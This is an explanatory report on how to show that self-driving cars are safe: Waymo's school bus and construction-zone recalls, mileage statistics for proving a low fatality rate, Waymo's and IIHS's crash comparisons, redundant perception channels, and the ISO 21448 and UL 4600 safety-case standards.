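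On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential. In Austin, about three-quarters of the violations came before that date, so NHTSA must have counted a different set of incidents, probably including many that Waymo reported itself.

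The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The defect was widespread for only about two months before the update was complete. If there were ten incidents a month before the update and two and a half a month after it, nine school months would still produce about 22 incidents after the fix, compared with 20 before it. NHTSA would need the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period to tell whether the fix worked. It also has to separate the incidents by cause, since an error by a remote worker is little evidence of whether the precedence rule works.

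Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this statement. The Austin figures make the claim plausible, but the eight months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) mentions a separate NHTSA investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries. The recall query was still open in early December 2026.

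### Waymo's other recalls

Waymo had recalled its software before. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. The software detected the pickup but mispredicted its path, which makes these collisions the closest parallel to the school bus incidents. In May 2024, a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a utility pole that the software had given a low damage score. A recall in May 2025 covered low-speed collisions with gates and chains.

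The 2026 recalls look more like the school bus case. A notice from NHTSA (2026) describes one involving cars that might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports another, which followed incidents where cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

Waymo restricted where its cars could go while it looked for a remedy for each of these defects. It tightened its weather limits for the flooded roads, and it limited freeway driving until it had begun to update the software, according to its construction-zone filing with NHTSA (2026). It refused to do the same for school buses. Austin had asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, more than eight hours of every school day, which would have been expensive for a taxi company. Keeping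 cars off only the streets with school bus stops, at pick-up and drop-off times, would have cost much less and would have protected children even from failures whose causes Waymo had not yet found.

The construction-zone remedy may not have lasted either. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June 2026. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into restricted construction zones on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the total at 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. Nobody has shown publicly that the November incidents had the same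 cause as those in June. Asianet Newsable (2025) reported that NHTSA closed an earlier investigation, which also included cars entering construction zones, in July 2025 because of Waymo's recalls.

### Testing a fix for a rare failure

In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed.

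A test of this size could hardly have ruled them out. Suppose that each car approached a bus every two minutes, which makes 240 encounters, and that the software fails once in 1,000. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

0.999^240 ≈ 0.79, or 79 per cent.

Faulty software would pass such a test about four times in five. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The failure could be even rarer in a car park than on the street, because a car park lacks the traffic that might lead the software to infer that the car is blocking someone. The test may still have been useful for collecting data on the district's buses, which the Texas Tribune reports Waymo was doing, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the buses' signals.

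Engineers learn more per test if they recreate the situations in which the failure is common. They can simulate a recorded event with small changes, such as a bus two metres further on or another vehicle behind. If the old software drives on in 80 per cent of these variations and the new software stays put in ten out of ten, luck is a very poor explanation, because unchanged software would produce that result with a probability of 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. Ten well-chosen simulations can therefore provide more information about a known defect than hundreds of ordinary encounters. However, they provide none about a car that never stops for the bus, or about a worker in Michigan who answers "No".

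To find failures that nobody has yet identified, Waymo needs large numbers of real encounters. It could run a new release in the background on cars that the old release is still driving, and record each time the new one would have moved off while a stop arm was out. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus a day, one school day would supply the 3,000 encounters without letting the new software pass a bus. Someone would still need another source, such as the cameras on the buses, to establish when the stop arms were out.

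## How many miles prove a vehicle safe? The RAND calculation and Waymo's record

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles on American roads without killing anyone before its record was good evidence that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. This figure comes from the same arithmetic as the 3,000 encounters needed to test Waymo's school bus fix. Waymo has now driven almost that far, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but its record cannot yet settle whether it causes more deaths than they would.

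### Three divided by the distance

Suppose a fleet kills people at a fixed rate of *r* deaths per mile and drives *n* miles. The chance that nobody dies is

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*rn*).

A high death rate would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the highest rate they cannot reject is

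*r* = 3 ÷ *n*.

After one million miles without a death, a fleet could therefore still have a fatality rate of three per million miles, about 275 times that of human drivers.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research institute, applied this method to deaths on American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. The same cars could drive that far in two months.

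If one person dies, the upper limit rises from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the fleet must drive 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

### Measuring a rate and showing an improvement

A record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on a fleet's death rate. Measuring the rate itself takes far more driving, because the estimate becomes precise only after many deaths. If a fleet has *x* deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √*x* of the estimate, so a 20 per cent margin requires 96 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

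Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If *h* is the human death rate and *r* is the fleet's true rate, the distance is

*n* = *r* × (1.645 + *z*)² ÷ (*h* − *r*)².

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring a fleet safer at 5 per cent, while *z* sets the chance of detecting a fleet that really is safer. For a fleet with 20 per cent fewer deaths, *z* = 0 gives 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time requires *z* = 0.842, which gives 11 billion miles.

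Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes estimates of this size from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, and points out that their models all use the bell curve. That curve fits counts of one or two deaths badly, but it works well for the 43 to 99 deaths a fleet would have over RAND's 5 to 11 billion miles. The distances are so long mainly because 20 per cent is a small improvement to detect.

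| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed to show it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 80% | about 580 million |
| 90% | about 435 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for 5 and 20 per cent. The distances for 80 and 90 per cent come from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, because the bell curve would be inaccurate for so few deaths. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* makes a similar point about cars that are ten times better than human drivers. It also notes that the RAND researchers said road testing alone would be too slow, not that testing such cars was impossible.

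### New software, new cities and shared causes

All these calculations assume that the fleet is one unchanging system, that the mix of driving conditions stays the same, and that crashes are independent of each other, but none of these assumptions is true of real fleets.

Kalra and Paddock expected developers to improve their cars during testing, and warned that this could increase the distance needed because the early miles would come from an earlier version of the car. Updates can also make a car worse, as Waymo's did before the school bus recall. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. If a company drives that much and replaces its software every eight weeks, each version covers 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on one version's death rate would be about 9 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. Combining all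 versions gives a much lower limit, but it applies to an average across versions that the company has mostly stopped using.

The mix of driving conditions changes when a fleet enters a new city or meets new weather. According to Waymo, none of the cities in its safety comparison gets much snow, so its record provides no direct evidence about driving in snow. If 1 per cent of Waymo's 271 million miles had been in snow without a death, the upper limit on the death rate in snow would be about 110 per 100 million miles, or 100 times the overall human rate.

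Crashes are not independent when the cars share software. For example, the two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix made the same mistake. If a fault typically causes ten crashes before engineers correct it, a clean record puts an upper bound of 3 ÷ *n* on the rate of such faults, but the crash rate could be as high as 30 ÷ *n*.

The fatality rate for human drivers also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall to better vehicle design. A fleet that was safer than the average driver when testing began might no longer be safer when testing ended.

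### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo that covered the first 56.7 million miles.

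Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, because they drive more than the average motorist in busy districts, which have more crashes per mile. An estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo also divides the human injury rate by 0.68. It makes no correction for underreporting of crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

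The comparison counts vehicles in crashes, regardless of fault. This is the right unit because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
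| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, with the human rate taken as exact. That assumption makes little difference because human drivers cover so many more miles than Waymo's vehicles.

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent, outside the interval of 79 to 85. Waymo bases the correction on a national estimate and acknowledges that underreporting may vary by place. Even so, no plausible error in that estimate would eliminate the reduction.

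The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles without one. The upper limit on its crash rate there is 3 ÷ 8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the record does not show that the cars are safer than human drivers in Atlanta.

### An independent check

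The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64, which was 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as in Waymo's figures.

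IIHS's results differed widely between cities, with 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property and studied an earlier period. The IIHS study is not fully independent, because it relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless miles.

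Some evidence does not depend on mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the proportion of crashes of each type. If the rate of one type falls by more than the overall rate, that type becomes a smaller proportion of the total. The results agree with the earlier study of Waymo's rates, which found especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. In Waymo's latest figures, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88.

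### Which human drivers?

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure how its cars change the current level of safety, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober and attentive people drive. This is a fair answer for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but it does not show that a Waymo car is safer than a careful driver.

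The average also includes old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent cars. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

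A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans compared Waymo with professional drivers instead. It concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one crash makes up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone, and one of the struck cars bumped a Waymo.

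If the case is based on three crashes, as this implies, chance alone makes the ratio very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the ride-hail drivers' rate, so the data are consistent with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous than those drivers. Waymo also drove its millions of driverless miles outside New York, and crash rates vary a lot between cities. The report's statistics are weak, but it is sensible to compare a taxi service with professional drivers, as the report does.

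*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that safety advocates have also called Waymo's data incomplete. Injury rates are hard to compare because an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, whereas an ordinary car always has a driver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply, because if empty cars explained much of the drop in injuries, injury crashes would have fallen by more than airbag crashes.

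Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records leave out vehicles that were not touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crash reports, describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, the comparison would exclude this crash even if the Waymo had contributed to it. The rule applies equally to Waymos and human drivers, but it could favour Waymo if its cars obstruct other traffic more often than human drivers do.

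### Too few miles for deaths

CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argued that 96 million miles were too few to judge the death rate, since human drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost three times those 96 million miles, but it still does not report deaths separately because that is too few for a statistically significant result.

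At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. With no deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would have been about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But the death in the Tesla crash counts if the comparison includes every crash in which a Waymo was hit, as Waymo's other comparisons do. One death raises the limit to 1.75 per 100 million miles. Excluding a crash that Waymo did nothing to cause would be fair only if researchers also excluded every human driver who was hit through no fault of their own. The national rate is only a rough standard here because it includes freeways and country roads.

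If Waymo's cars really are involved in 80 per cent fewer deaths, they would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing it. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would reach that distance around the start of 2028.

In the meantime, Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that Waymo's cars would avoid many deaths that human drivers cause. They cannot show how many deaths the software would cause in situations that people handle easily, because a collection of human crashes leaves those situations out.

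The low number of serious injuries is also encouraging, but robotaxis may not have the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers. A rare software fault at high speed could kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

### Failures that an average can hide

Suppose that 10 of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers would have happened in one unusual situation, such as temporary lanes around roadworks. If Waymo's cars were five times as dangerous there, 50 of their 183 injury crashes would have happened in that situation, and the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent.

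Herd and colleagues recommend separate rates for each situation for perception components. Separate rates would reveal such a weakness, but they also divide the evidence into smaller samples, which reduces statistical power. Waymo says it combines results from different software releases to avoid this loss of power.

Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. When Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, they had no collisions, so those incidents did not affect the company's injury rate. Waymo accepts that its record cannot establish whether a new release is safe enough, and it uses a safety case for that decision.

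### Starting from a cautious prior

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything engineers learned before the vehicle drove on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. Engineers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update it with the driving record. But nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible death rate, and small arbitrary choices in the prior can strongly affect the result.

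Researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. Engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent sure the fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

In this example, the least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate, *h*. It puts the other 10 per cent just above *h*, because among fleets more dangerous than human drivers, those are the most likely to have a clean record by luck. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers is at least

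0.9 × *e*^(−0.1*hn*) ÷ (0.9 × *e*^(−0.1*hn*) + 0.1 × *e*^(−*hn*)).

The result depends heavily on how sure the engineers were at the start.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 50% | 300 million |

With 50 per cent initial confidence, the method needs more miles than RAND's 275 million. This is possible because the two 95 per cent figures mean different things. RAND's figure means a fleet with the human death rate would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, given its record and the prior.

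A single death in 76 million miles would lower the guaranteed probability from 95 per cent to at most about 66 per cent. This is because a fleet with the human fatality rate is ten times as likely to kill someone on any given mile as a fleet with a tenth of that rate.

The method reduces the test driving needed only if the initial 90 per cent confidence is justified. Evidence for it could come from simulations, track tests and the record of an earlier software version. But developers who have overlooked a hazard will not have tested for it, and the oversight that makes the car dangerous may also lead them to state 90 per cent confidence. Although the method protects against a badly shaped prior, it does not correct for this overconfidence.

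### Multiplying the failure rates of two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed another way to reduce the amount of driving needed to prove a vehicle safe. It builds two separate perception channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each should be able to detect hazards alone, so the car misses a hazard only when both channels fail.

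Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

By the zero-failure formula, engineers would need 30,000 failure-free hours to show that one channel meets its target. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by testing the whole system would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 mph. Testing the channels separately is 10,000 times quicker.

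The saving disappears if the channels have even a few failures in common. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures also affect the other, the joint rate is about

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is 100 times the rate for independent channels, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures. Making each channel ten times better at handling its separate problems would barely reduce the rate.

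Channels can fail together even if they share no parts or code. Suppose that both work perfectly except in dense fog, which occurs in 1 hour out of 100, and that in each foggy hour each channel independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Each channel's average failure rate is then 10⁻⁴ per hour. Both fail in 1 foggy hour out of 10,000, which is one hour in a million overall, or 10⁻⁶ again. Multiplying the two averages would give 10⁻⁸, which is too low because both channels fail only in fog.

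### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on one million more inputs.

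The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 130 expected if failures had been independent. In the worst cases, eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a confidence well above 99 per cent. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

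In the experiment, only one program failed on most of the inputs that caused a failure, so a second version can still help. Cameras and radar also differ much more than two students' programs do, because they rely on different physics. But Mobileye's two channels could still share weaknesses if the same people defined what counts as an obstacle, labelled the training data or overlooked an unusual object for both. And redundant perception gives no protection when the perception is right but the car's reasoning is wrong, as in the school bus recall.

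Engineers therefore have to measure how often both channels fail together. To support a joint failure rate near 10⁻⁸, they would have to show that no more than about 1 in 10,000 failures of one channel coincides with a failure of the other. That would require observing 30,000 failures of one channel with no coinciding failure of the other. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them on ordinary roads would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly.

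A weaker claim is easier to support. If one channel fails 300 times and the other never fails at the same moments, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent, for the proportion of shared failures and about 10⁻⁶ for the joint rate. Engineers can produce those failures on purpose, with artificial fog, dirty lenses or recordings of scenes that one channel is known to handle badly, but the result then applies only to the difficulties they thought to include.

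## ISO 21448 and the safety case: arguing about situations nobody has listed

Engineers can test a car only in difficult situations they have thought of or encountered. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, requires them to search for more such situations and to show that the risk from any they have not found is acceptable. Developers usually make this argument in a safety case, and the European and UN rules for driverless vehicles rely heavily on such arguments.

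### What ISO 26262 leaves out

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) divides their causes into random hardware errors, such as a failed memory chip, and systematic errors, such as a programming mistake. In both cases, something departs from its specification. Engineers can write down what each part should do, work out what happens if it doesn't, and test most strictly where the harm would be worst.

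Nobody can write a full specification of that kind for a pedestrian detector. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that the possible combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels. Developers therefore use training data instead of a written rule, so a network can miss a pedestrian without violating any specification. Uber's test car had no malfunction when it killed Elaine Herzberg, so the crash could have happened even if Uber had fully followed ISO 26262.

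ISO 21448 appeared in a preliminary version in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers risk from "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality" and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the Uber crash, Burton classes the software's failure to detect Herzberg correctly as an insufficiency and the operator's failure to watch the road as foreseeable misuse.

### From a triggering condition to a hazard

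ISO 21448 describes hazards that begin when a triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a design weakness, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency. The weak component then produces a wrong output, which may cause the vehicle to behave hazardously.

Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. The sign is the triggering condition, and the weakness is that the network was not trained on similar signs. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

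Tracing the whole chain helps engineers choose a remedy, because different weaknesses can produce the same wrong output. A network might miss a stop sign because of a confusing sticker on it or because glare has washed out the image. Training the network on more images of signs with stickers would not help it with glare.

ISO 21448 also divides all the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas.

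| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses on a clear day and the car stops | Area 2: the camera loses a pedestrian in low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody tested, which the car avoids | Area 3: a glass building reflects the sun into the camera at noon, and nobody has tested this |

Developers shrink area 2 by improving the design or restricting where the car drives. They shrink area 3 by searching for hazards, and each one they find moves into area 2 until they deal with it. They cannot measure area 3 directly, because it consists of hazards they have not found.

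### Low sun, step by step

Suppose a company is developing a car that drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h and uses cameras to detect pedestrians. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The engineers identify the hazard. The car may fail to brake for someone crossing in low sun, because the sun saturates part of the image and the training data contain few such scenes.
2. They set an acceptance criterion, which is the highest risk they will tolerate. Here it is one collision of this kind in 10 million hours.
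3. They estimate exposure. The car spends 2 per cent of its time in low sun, and during that time a pedestrian crosses its path once every 10 hours. One miss in ten leads to a collision, because most pedestrians stop or step back.
4. They calculate how often the car may miss a pedestrian in low sun:

10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000.

Tests then show that the camera misses 1 in 50, which is 40 times the acceptable rate. The engineers could add a radar. It would have to detect at least 39 in every 40 pedestrians that the camera misses, and the engineers would need to measure this on those pedestrians, since they may also be harder to detect by radar.

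They could also limit the car to 30 km/h in low sun. With half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², it would need about 9 metres to stop instead of 21, so the camera would have more time to detect the pedestrian. The car would have to recognise low sun, but it could do this without a good image by calculating the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading. It would sometimes slow down unnecessarily when a cloud covered the sun, which is a fairly minor false alarm.

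Under the zero-failure rule used for mileage, the engineers need about 6,000 low-sun encounters without a miss to show that the improved car misses no more than 1 in 2,000. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take 3 million hours. Driving only when the sun is low would take 60,000 hours, and staging one encounter with a dummy every five minutes would take 500 hours. The staged result applies to real pedestrians only if the dummies, their clothing and the backgrounds are realistic enough.

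The engineers also drive without a script to look for hazards they have not listed. One day at noon, a glass building reflects sunlight into the camera, which loses a pedestrian. A rule that slows the car according to the sun's position would not have slowed it here, so the engineers return to the first step with a new triggering condition.

Under ISO 21448, the developer chooses the acceptance criteria and how much evidence is needed to show they are met. The standard does not set a number of hours or miles after which the developer can stop searching for unknown scenarios. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires validation that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires monitoring after release to check that estimate and find new risks. The decision to stop searching is therefore partly a judgement that further searching would reveal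 little.

### Requirements as limits on uncertainty

The limit of 1 miss in 2,000 restricts how uncertain the car's perception may be, without specifying how the software must interpret an image. Czarnecki and Salay propose writing all safety requirements for perception in this form. They borrow the idea from measurement science, where engineers usually cannot know the true value of a quantity, so they state a range it could reasonably fall in.

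A requirement would give the detection range, the permitted uncertainty and the time allowed for each driving situation. The car in low sun, for example, might have to detect a crossing pedestrian at 15 metres within 0.3 seconds and miss no more than 1 in 2,000. The limits should depend on the danger, since a car must detect a large pothole for safety but slight roughness only for comfort.

Some sources of uncertainty can also be measured. If people labelling the same images often disagree about who counts as a pedestrian, the definition is unclear. If a monitor flags many unfamiliar inputs on the road, the training data probably do not match the conditions there. Burton cautions that such calculations cover only uncertainty that engineers can express statistically. When a system registers no uncertainty, something outside it has to reveal the problem.

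### How likely is the next situation to be new?

The Good–Turing estimate offers a way to measure part of what developers have not seen. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking, and it needs only a count of how often each type of event has occurred:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all events seen.

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 encounters into types, such as "cyclist overtaking in rain", and 30 of the types appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3 per cent. A car with 50 encounters a day would meet a new type roughly once a week.

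An encounter would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 if its type appears just once among all 10,000, which is true of 30 encounters.

The estimate depends on how engineers define the types. If they separate cyclists with lights from those without, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If they label thin smoke as an overcast sky, smoke will never count as new. The estimate also holds only for the conditions in which they collected the data, and it does not measure how dangerous a new type will be.

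Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, objects to relying on testing until the surprises stop. He compares two companies' cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Both companies test for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they meet.

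| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found and fixed | almost all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | more than a billion | 1.01 million |

The second company has fixed about a thousand problems but made its car only 1 per cent better. Its problems resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many rare events together make up a substantial share of the total. Abrecht and colleagues warn that developers cannot neglect such events.

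The Good–Turing formula would have shown the difference. Nearly all of the second company's surprises would have occurred exactly once, so the formula would give a chance of about 99 per cent that the next surprise would be of a new kind. Koopman's argument therefore counts against the plan of finding and fixing every surprise, but not against the estimate.

It also shows how slowly the estimate can fall. In some heavy-tailed distributions, the chance of meeting something new falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of encounters. If the chance is 0.3 per cent after 10,000 encounters, reducing it to 0.03 per cent would take a million encounters, and reducing it to 0.003 per cent would take 100 million.

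### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

A test result also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent with those numbers reversed. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

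For a car, this effect can hide a hazard. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 50 in low sun and 1 in 5,000 otherwise. If 2 per cent of encounters happen in low sun, it misses about 1 in 1,700 overall. If only 0.2 per cent of the test images show low sun, it appears to miss 1 in 4,200.

Wiesbrock proposes describing the operational design domain (ODD) as a structured list of conditions and objects, with a probability for each. Engineers enter how common each condition is and how some conditions affect others, and an algorithm works out the probability of each combination. They can then draw test cases in realistic proportions or reweight existing results. The main worked example is obstacle detection for driverless trains.

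How often two conditions coincide depends on whether they are correlated. Children might be walking to school during 5 per cent of driving time, and the sun might be low during 4 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide during 0.2 per cent of driving time. But they often happen together on winter mornings, so the real figure could be several times higher.

Testing conditions in realistic proportions gives a fair average but little evidence about rare dangers. A realistic set of 10,000 encounters would contain only 200 in low sun, far fewer than the 6,000 needed in the earlier example. Engineers can test low sun much more heavily and then weight those results at 2 per cent in the average. They cannot weight a condition missing from the list, although drivers may still meet it.

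### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

A safety case brings this evidence together. It starts with a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on these streets", and divides it into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. It also states the assumptions behind these claims.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular tests. Koopman was its main author. The standard contains long lists of hazards and mistakes for developers to consider, and they have to explain why any they leave out do not apply. The lists let developers learn from other people's experience, including failures their own engineers have never met.

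UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show after release that a claim in the safety case is false. For the claim that cars stay stopped for school buses, an indicator could be the number of cars that drive past per 10,000 encounters. When that number exceeds its limit, the developer has to correct the car or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

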